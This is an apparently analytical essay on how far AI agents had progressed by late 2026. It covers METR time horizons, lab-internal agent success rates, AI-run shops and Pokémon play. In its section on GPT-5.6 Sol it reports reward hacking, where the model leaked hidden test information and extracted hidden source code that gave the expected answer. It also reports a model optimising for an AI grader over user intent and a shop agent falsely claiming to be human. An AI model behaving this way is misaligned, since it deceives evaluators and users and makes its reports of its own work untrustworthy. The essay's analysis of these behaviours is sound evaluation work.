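On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the model's figure as roughly 16 hours. Because that is at the limit of what METR could reliably measure, the result is much better evidence that Mythos had passed eight hours than that it had passed sixteen.

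The 16-hour result came early by the standard of METR's older trend. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, the longest horizon would have been somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Sixteen hours was also about sixteen times the best horizon in the spring of 2025. Responding to "AI 2027" that spring, Wyeth predicted that no such improvement would happen within two years, but it took a little over one.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that Mythos had saturated the benchmark only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of METR's tasks would still be too hard if it required 80% or 95%. He is right that saturation depends on the success rate. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only an hour or two, and METR has many tasks of that length. But even with that many tasks, the 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of curve.

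METR's chart also leaves out many models. In mid-2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a figure once a model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It also says nobody should treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Some other model may have passed eight hours before 20 February without METR measuring it.

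### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The time horizon measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR scored reward hacking. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

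METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

All three rules for scoring runs in which an agent cheats have drawbacks. Marking the run as a failure can make the agent look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Marking it as a success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Throwing out such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

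METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It based its belief that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

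The gap between 11 and 270 hours is so large partly because the suite was close to saturation. In the simplified example above, an agent that passes 26 of the 31 long tasks instead of 14 goes from a 12-hour horizon to a 270-hour one. How METR counted reward hacking had mattered less for a model with a shorter horizon. Smith reported that GPT-5.4, which METR added in April, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours when METR counted reward hacking as failure and about 13 hours when METR counted it as success. That estimate roughly doubled, whereas the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol grew by a factor of more than 20.

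The strict rule suits Wyeth's test best, since an agent that extracts the expected answer has not shown that it can do a day's work. But any cheating that METR's reviewers miss still counts as success and lengthens the horizon. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could score differently with different instructions.

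### How firm the crossing is

These are METR's estimates for the models on either side of the crossing, all on Time Horizon 1.1:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (corrected) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
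| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | roughly 16 hours | METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 starts below eight hours, so this result alone does not show whether it passed even the bottom of Wyeth's range. If the uncertainty below the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a five in six chance that the true figure was at least eight hours. The same rough calculation for Opus 4.5, using the uncertainty above its estimate, gives about one in six. Models therefore most likely passed eight hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in the winter of 2025–26.

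Those odds account for chance in which tasks METR had and in how the runs went, but not for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the intervals widened by only 14%. But the people METR timed might all have been unusually fast or unusually slow. If, as a group, they differed from typical professionals by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, the true horizon would then be about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

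Other corrections are smaller, and some raise the estimates while others lower them. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, which would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours. METR's own checks mostly shortened the estimate. METR found that leaving out the public tasks could lower Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours, below the 8-to-16-hour range.

Mythos's estimate has more room for error. If it fell by 40%, about as much as Opus 4.6's did in that check, it would still be between nine and ten hours. It would drop below eight hours only if several such corrections all lowered it, or if the human times were off by a factor of two or more.

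The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a third model, made by a different company, slightly strengthens the evidence because it makes it less likely that one model happened to suit METR's tasks. But all these models attempted the same tasks. If METR's long tasks are easier than their listed lengths suggest, every horizon in the table is too long, and only new tasks, not more models, could reveal the error.

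### The longer suite of November 2026

METR published results on new tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months across the old task suite and a longer one, Time Horizon 2, combined. The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, and they did worse on it.

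A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month pace METR first reported. The new figure falls between METR's two January estimates of about 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024.

If the horizon had grown at the new pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. This figure is an extrapolation, not a model's measured score. It would be well beyond a working week and about two doublings above the top of Wyeth's range.

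The longer suite also helps check the earlier results. On Time Horizon 1.1, a horizon of 12 or 16 hours was near the end of what METR could measure, and a handful of tasks could change the estimate greatly. If those tasks had made the spring horizons far too long, progress would probably have seemed to stall once METR added harder ones, but the exponential growth continued. Agents have therefore very likely passed eight hours on METR's scale, and have likely passed sixteen.

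Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. If three people each spend 100 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of skilled work to time it, so experts' estimates become harder to avoid as tasks get longer. This should affect the trend little, since doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis. The only bias the re-analysis could not test was that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is.

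On tasks this long, difficulty for AI may not increase as fast as the time humans need, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots that compare the two alongside any time horizon, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

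## Whether success on test tasks carries over to vague, week-long work

Citing press coverage of METR's latest results, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Much ordinary software and research work is messier than METR's original tasks, because the goal is unclear, other people are involved, or no program can check the result. Passing Wyeth's test is a good sign of competent agency only if agents that do well on clean tasks can also handle a fair amount of messy work.

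### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's 2025 paper itself lists ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes in an essay in Transformer. A program scores every task, so none can be very open-ended or depend much on value judgments. No task involves other autonomous agents, as colleagues or rivals. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily. During a test, an agent can usually repair a program it breaks and carry on, whereas repairing a shop's payment system after an afternoon's outage does not recover the lost sales.

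One of the paper's main authors adds, in METR's later note on the limits of time horizons, that the tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. At the start of 2026 none of the tasks involved any back-and-forth with a person. The note gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. The benchmark cannot show whether it could replace someone who works on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or whether it could do the job with no feedback at all. The same is true of a one-week horizon, since few people work for a week without speaking to whoever wants the result. The newsletter Understanding AI likewise describes METR's tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work.

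Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their own set but improved on them about as quickly as on the cleaner ones. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, though even the messiest of those tasks was clean enough for a program to score.

Automatic scoring can also make test results overstate real-world performance, because AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. To avoid any overstatement, METR would need scorable tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on, and its note says such tasks are hard to make.

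Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have aimed their training at these subjects, where computers can check the answers. The paper warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Asking or assuming

Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete inactive customers from a database. "Inactive" could mean that a customer has bought nothing for a year or has closed their account. An excellent programmer could miss the ambiguity, ask a question the manager cannot answer, or misapply the manager's answer.

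Whether to ask depends on the cost of being wrong. If the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess wastes L hours of work, and a question costs c hours of the manager's attention and the agent's waiting, then asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose the chance p that a guess is wrong is 10%, and asking a question takes 15 minutes. On a one-hour job, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the agent should guess. On a 40-hour job where the mistake shows up only at the end, guessing wastes four hours on average, so the agent should ask.

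Longer jobs also contain more ambiguities that an agent can misjudge. If a week's work has ten, and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong on each, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time, even if it writes perfect code. This calculation is simplified, since in real work one wrong guess may lead to others and some hardly matter. Still, an agent could have a time horizon of weeks on fully specified tasks and fail most week-long jobs that begin with a short, vague request.

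A benchmark can test whether an agent asks for missing information by deleting a detail from a complete specification. The agent then attempts the task in three versions: with the full specification, with the detail missing and nobody to ask, and with the detail missing but a simulated user available who knows it. If the user's presence hardly helps, the agent isn't asking, or is asking about the wrong things. If the agent scores as well with the user as it did with the full specification, it can clarify well. The benchmark should also leave some specifications complete, so that an agent gains nothing by asking about everything. This test would still be easier than work in a real office, because the simulated user always knows the answer and never changes their mind. METR's horizons correspond to the version with the full specification.

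AI companies already encourage people to give agents vague, week-long work. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it suggested that users pick a job that would take a week, let the model interview them for the specification, and check back the next morning. This is a developer's pitch and doesn't measure how well agents do such work. It also leaves out the hardest part, which is noticing that something is unclear, because the agent is told to conduct an interview. Anthropic also tells users to supply success criteria for the model to check its work against. The user and the agent have therefore made the task much clearer before the long stretch of work begins.

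A model may get better at solving problems without getting better at understanding what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. He thought the model was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had in mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. Zvi's review is one writer's opinion plus a collection of users' reactions, most of them negative.

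Ryan Greenblatt, who ran agents on very large projects for Redwood Research in early 2026, expected that 15 minutes of tips from a person every day or so would help them a lot. The agents often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project, but they were not very good at using the advice they got.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

Some of the best evidence on messier work comes from AI companies, which have started to publish how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks the agents completed on their own.

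Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring a training run can take a person an afternoon but require few decisions, so hours are an even rougher guide to difficulty here than on METR's tasks.

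OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate, but they may also come to trust the agents with harder jobs, which lowers it.

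Even work that looks finished may not be usable. TechRadar reports that it can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Some of the researchers complained to OpenAI of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before running anything at scale. METR found similar problems in agents' code in 2025.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's if we assume that METR's formula applies to them and that every task takes the geometric mean of its time band, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Two success rates then determine the curve relating success to task length.

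| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. If the curve is right, the agents became much more likely to finish a half-day job but only slightly more reliable on small ones. Three of the four horizons in the table are below two hours, outside the range of the data, so only October's 50% figure has much direct support.

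The author and investor Naam reached similar conclusions from the companies' charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That adjustment makes sense for measuring technical skill, but coping with an ambiguous request is part of competent agency, so the lower, unadjusted figure is arguably better for Wyeth's purposes.

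Naam compared these horizons with those METR's chart would predict for the latest models, given their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' respective horizons. He also found that OpenAI's progress at 80% success between June and October was far slower than the chart would suggest. However, the predicted horizons are not measurements, and 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve, so the factor of 33 includes any error in the prediction as well as the difference between benchmarks and work.

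Part of the gap between the METR and OpenAI estimates probably arises because METR times people who are new to a project. In a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At that ratio, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about two to eight hours. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes is at the bottom of that range. If OpenAI estimated times for researchers who already knew the project, this difference could explain most of the gap at 50% success, but probably not at 80%, where Naam found the gap to be much wider than tenfold.

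Greenblatt had estimated in March that agents' horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and he didn't think the gap was growing quickly. Naam's comparison suggests that it has grown since. People still disagree about how to interpret it, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The explanation affects how quickly agents could improve. An agent that fails because it doesn't know the project could improve quickly with better notes and access to past discussions, while one that fails because it makes poor decisions needs a better model.

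In a small poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. An engineer can handle a vague week-long assignment and ask questions about it, so the result is some evidence that agents can do such work too. But agents also work fast, at any hour and several at a time, and a researcher could prefer them for those reasons while still having to define every job and check every result.

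Anthropic's staff seem to work similarly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent nearly three months examining the company's internal data in 2026, and that staff said research there advanced mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR nevertheless estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use probably accounted for most of the difference. METR stressed how uncertain this was, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Abram's argument that AI can speed up AI research before it becomes a generally competent agent.

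### How agents finish months of work when checking is easy

Greenblatt's large projects went far better than one would expect from the record at OpenAI, although he ran them months earlier with weaker models. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years each. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, and they left bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind.

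METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes similar success on MirrorCode tasks that would take humans weeks. In these tasks, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code.

In all these projects, an agent can check its own work quickly and easily. The behaviour of an existing program, for instance, shows exactly what a correct copy should do. The agent writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until its budget runs out. It can add better tests along the way, or several agents can write tests separately so that one agent's omission does less harm.

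Some arithmetic shows how much this can help. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result.

| Share of errors caught and fixed | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Half | 8% |
| 95% | 78% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, but good tests let it usually complete a project it would otherwise be very unlikely to finish. In real projects, many errors aren't fatal, which makes success more likely than the table suggests, but agents sometimes fail to fix the errors they find, which makes it less likely.

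Easy checking also helps in training, because companies can run the same kind of test millions of times and reward the model for passing. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three kinds: those an agent can check itself as it works, those with a score that the company can use in training but the agent can't easily see or reproduce, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he's right, checking during the work matters more than checking during training, since companies can train on both of the first two kinds.

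Competent agency includes noticing and repairing one's own mistakes, and on these tasks the agent relies on tests to find many of them. But the agent usually wrote those tests, and building a good way to catch one's own errors is part of being competent. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to work where nobody can write such a test. An agent that relies on tests will have trouble when its mistake is in choosing what to build.

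Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which measurements to use and how to set up the work, though he reused much of it on other projects. The agents still chose priorities poorly and tended to stop before trying anything difficult. He had to remind them of the priorities, push them to continue and tell them to clean up their code, which his instructions had already asked for. The code was poor, though he later found ways to make most of it acceptable. None of these failures was disastrous, because the agents could keep testing and improving. On a vaguer project, tests might not reveal that the agents had chosen the wrong priority in the first hour.

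Some software is also hard to build through small improvements, even when it is easy to check. Greenblatt's examples are programs that run across many machines at once and programs that depend on clever algorithms. His estimate that agents' horizons were about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify tasks than on METR's tasks therefore applies only to tasks that need few new ideas. This estimate and his estimate for work inside AI companies together suggest that METR's tasks are much harder for agents than easily checked work that needs few new ideas, but somewhat easier than ordinary software work.

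### Research ideas and judgment

Agents do less well when progress depends on new ideas, even when the task has a clear score. Greenblatt had them try to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized heavily. He tentatively estimated that they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments, and they were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time.

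The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a larger experiment of this kind that METR ran in 2026. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per attempt, including computing costs.

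GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work for each 1%. By that measure, the two newer models did the equivalent of two to three days of skilled research, far less than the months of progress that agents have made on programs they can test easily. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

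The evidence is thinner for tasks that have no score, and the results are worse. For the November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities for its own use, and its staff graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. METR did see improvement, rating Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar" and that of models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. If both findings are true, the bar must be lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it.

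Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that the small number of tasks of either kind makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Still, other evidence points the same way. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had a 29% success rate at building environments for training and testing models, compared with 72% at answering technical questions. METR's June report found agents significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or working out what an opponent would do.

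Greenblatt met the same weakness when he tried to automate research on AI safety. Early on, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of an assignment. Once he had worked around that, the main obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He could still get them to complete pieces of relatively straightforward projects that would take a person from a day to a few weeks. He often made up for their poor judgment by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would need to, even though much of the extra work had little value. Of his experiments, this is probably the closest to messy, week-long work, and he describes it as a partial success that took a good deal of his own effort.

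He suspects that judgment improves more slowly than other abilities because it comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall, though he also thought it might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would narrow the difference.

OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, researchers working on pretraining said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.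 These accounts come from a small number of staff, who may not remember exactly where an idea came from.

### Whether agents have passed the one-week test

The test a reader proposed to Wyeth in 2025 requires agents to succeed frequently at messy, week-long software tasks that involve clarification and debugging. Agents have completed week-long tasks, including the debugging, when the specifications were clear. The evidence is much weaker for frequent success, messy tasks, and clarification.

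The closest announcement came in September 2026, when OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the tasks as well-defined, and OpenAI's data showed that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. That month OpenAI also reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. So an agent that can complete some jobs of several days may not do so often.

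If the October curve in the table above continued to 40 hours, agents would complete about one in eight week-long jobs without help. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover tasks of at most eight hours. It may also underestimate how agents would do on the reader's test, which allows questions, because OpenAI's figures count only what the agents did alone. An agent that asked a sensible question and then finished the job would pass the test but might not count as a success for OpenAI. To reach even a 50% success rate on week-long jobs, though, the answers to such questions would have to turn more than two fifths of the failures into successes. This is doubtful for the models of early 2026, because in Greenblatt's experience agents used advice poorly, but later models may use it better.

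Agents had probably not passed the one-week test by November 2026, at least on the kind of research work that OpenAI measures. At the implied rate of one doubling every five months, their 50% horizon for unaided work of this kind would reach 40 hours in about 21 months, in mid-2028. They could pass the test sooner if they ask good questions, or later if their judgment improves as slowly as Greenblatt suspects.

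## Agency outside software: businesses, games and resistance to deception

Wyeth's doubts about agency came from how AI agents performed when running a vending machine and playing a video game. Agents have since finished the game. They still lose money running real shops, although they earn far more in a simulated one than they did in 2025.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, designed most of the business experiments. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and results varied greatly.

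The second version lasts a simulated year. It adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer on the other benchmarks that Andon Labs listed in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026). No person supervises the agent, and the simulator handles all the physical work.

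The agent starts with $500. In July 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin put the usual final balance at about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). In August Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 while competing against other models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

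The $63,000 figure is an estimate, not a measurement of what ordinary people earn. Wiblin explains that the best strategy is odd: haggle until suppliers charge almost nothing, then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. A person who missed this strategy would presumably earn much less. But the models miss it because they don't look for the overall approach that would make the most money, which resembles the poor prioritization Greenblatt saw in his software projects.

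### Real machines, a shop and a café

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the business that Wyeth found so unimpressive, a small shop in Anthropic's office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Claude lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts.

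By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. The agent running a machine at the Wall Street Journal did especially badly, even though a second agent acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the journalists manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

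In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI manager. According to Fortune (2026), the software uses a lead agent to direct other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customers. People do the physical work, but no person is supposed to make business decisions.

The shop's manager, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Luna interviewed and hired staff, but it neglected the window displays and ordered too many toilet seat covers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

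By early July the shop's balance had dropped by $30,000, from $94,000 to $64,000. Three months' rent would account for about $22,500 of that, so silly purchases can explain only a small part of the loss, and the larger problem was that the shop didn't sell enough to cover its rent. In September a visitor from SFGate found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

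The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits and advertised for baristas. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café.

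In its first two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, or about $170 a day. Business seems to have got worse since then. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Neither business has a human-run equivalent for comparison, and Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also close within a few years. A fairer test would give a first-time manager the same budget and only a phone and a computer. Still, the agents handled permits, hiring and suppliers well enough to open the businesses, which is much more than Claude had to do in Anthropic's office.

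The AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world goals, has had similarly modest results. Wiblin reports that in one to two years the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and drew 23 people to an event in a park. The earlier models forgot what they were doing, and people had to rescue them. By mid-2026 they stayed on track much better but spent too much time planning. The models, the projects and the supporting software all changed, so these results don't show how fast the agents improved.

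### Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, a player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and defeats a series of opponents. An agent has to remember where it has been and pursue a distant goal through thousands of small moves. It plays through a harness, software that connects the model to the game and may do some of the work, such as turning the screen into text.

In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon for more than a month without finishing the game, Engadget reported in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. It needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, one of the game's main stages. Its helper software gave it a navigation tool and text taken from the game's memory, according to the blogger qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. Gemini finished a Pokémon game that year, but with changing helper software that Wyeth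 called cheating.

Claude beat Pokémon Red in 2026. By then its developers had removed several aids, including hints about what was on the screen and a second copy of Claude that criticized its play, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*. They had also added others, such as a way to save screenshots for later. *On getting unstuck* attributes much of the success to gradual improvement in the models' memory, spatial reasoning and ability to avoid tunnel vision.

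In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using vision alone. This is the best answer to Wyeth's complaint about helper software. However, qingze notes that Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of moves or the number of attempts. In the closest academic test, where models see only screenshots and press buttons in real time, the best models completed less than 1% of a similar Pokémon game.

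A good harness can get a very weak player through a whole game. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) describes Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options. While Jev played, Claude Opus 5 watched for failures and rewrote the options. The harness went through 474 recorded changes. When another developer let Jev press the buttons directly, it never left the first town.

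A system can also finish the game without playing it well. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025), a competition among more than 100 teams in Pokémon battles and fast play-throughs, found considerable gaps between language models, specialist game-playing systems and the best human players.

### Does a competent agent have to be hard to fool?

The Wall Street Journal's machine failed because people tricked it. Wyeth would call this a failure of agency, since an agent must resist bad but convincing ideas from other people, its helpers and its own reasoning.

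Wyeth argues by analogy with mathematics, where someone who tries to prove a false statement tends to end up constructing strange special cases, because true theorems are easiest to misuse there. An agent reasoning towards a goal can go wrong in the same way, by searching until it finds a mistake that gives the desired answer. Wyeth also held a weaker position, that even if an agent can do without resistance to deception, an extreme lack of it probably means that something deeper is missing.

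The reader who questioned Wyeth doubted that automating AI research requires resistance to deception, which seems right for deception by other people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, and Anthropic attributed this partly to weak robustness against adversarial agents. But Opus 4.8 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in METR's NanoGPT experiment, so this weakness evidently did not hold it back there.

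Agents can also fool themselves, which is a more general problem than being deceived by others. At Mt. Moon, a cave early in Pokémon Red, one version of Claude concluded that it had to let all its Pokémon faint to get out. Mona invented a floor plan for the café's outdoor seating application. Greenblatt's research agents, whose work matters directly for automating AI research, sometimes thought a result was good when it wasn't.

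More reasoning may also make performance worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much more on the benchmark at a lower reasoning effort than at the maximum. Wyeth's argument would predict this, although longer reasoning might also have lowered earnings by making the model more scrupulous or cluttering its memory.

A research agent mostly needs to catch its own mistakes and those of any agents whose work it uses, so "robust self-verification", the name suggested in the original thread, fits the requirement better than general resistance to deception. An agent running a shop needs both, because customers and suppliers have reasons to mislead it.

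### Poor eyesight, weak motivation or lack of competence

The same reader did not want poor vision or lack of motivation to count against an agent's competence, so it matters how many of these failures resulted from either one.

Poor eyesight is the easier explanation to test, because the agent can be given the contents of the screen as text. If it then plays well, eyesight was the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had some of this help and still got stuck. Jev, which never looks at the screen, crossed one ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Poor eyesight surely slowed the early runs, but it can't be the whole explanation.

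One could test motivation by describing a proposed discount to the same model outside the shop and asking whether the owner should agree to it. A model that advises against the discount but grants it when a customer asks has a problem with motivation, while one that fails to calculate that the shop would lose money lacks competence.

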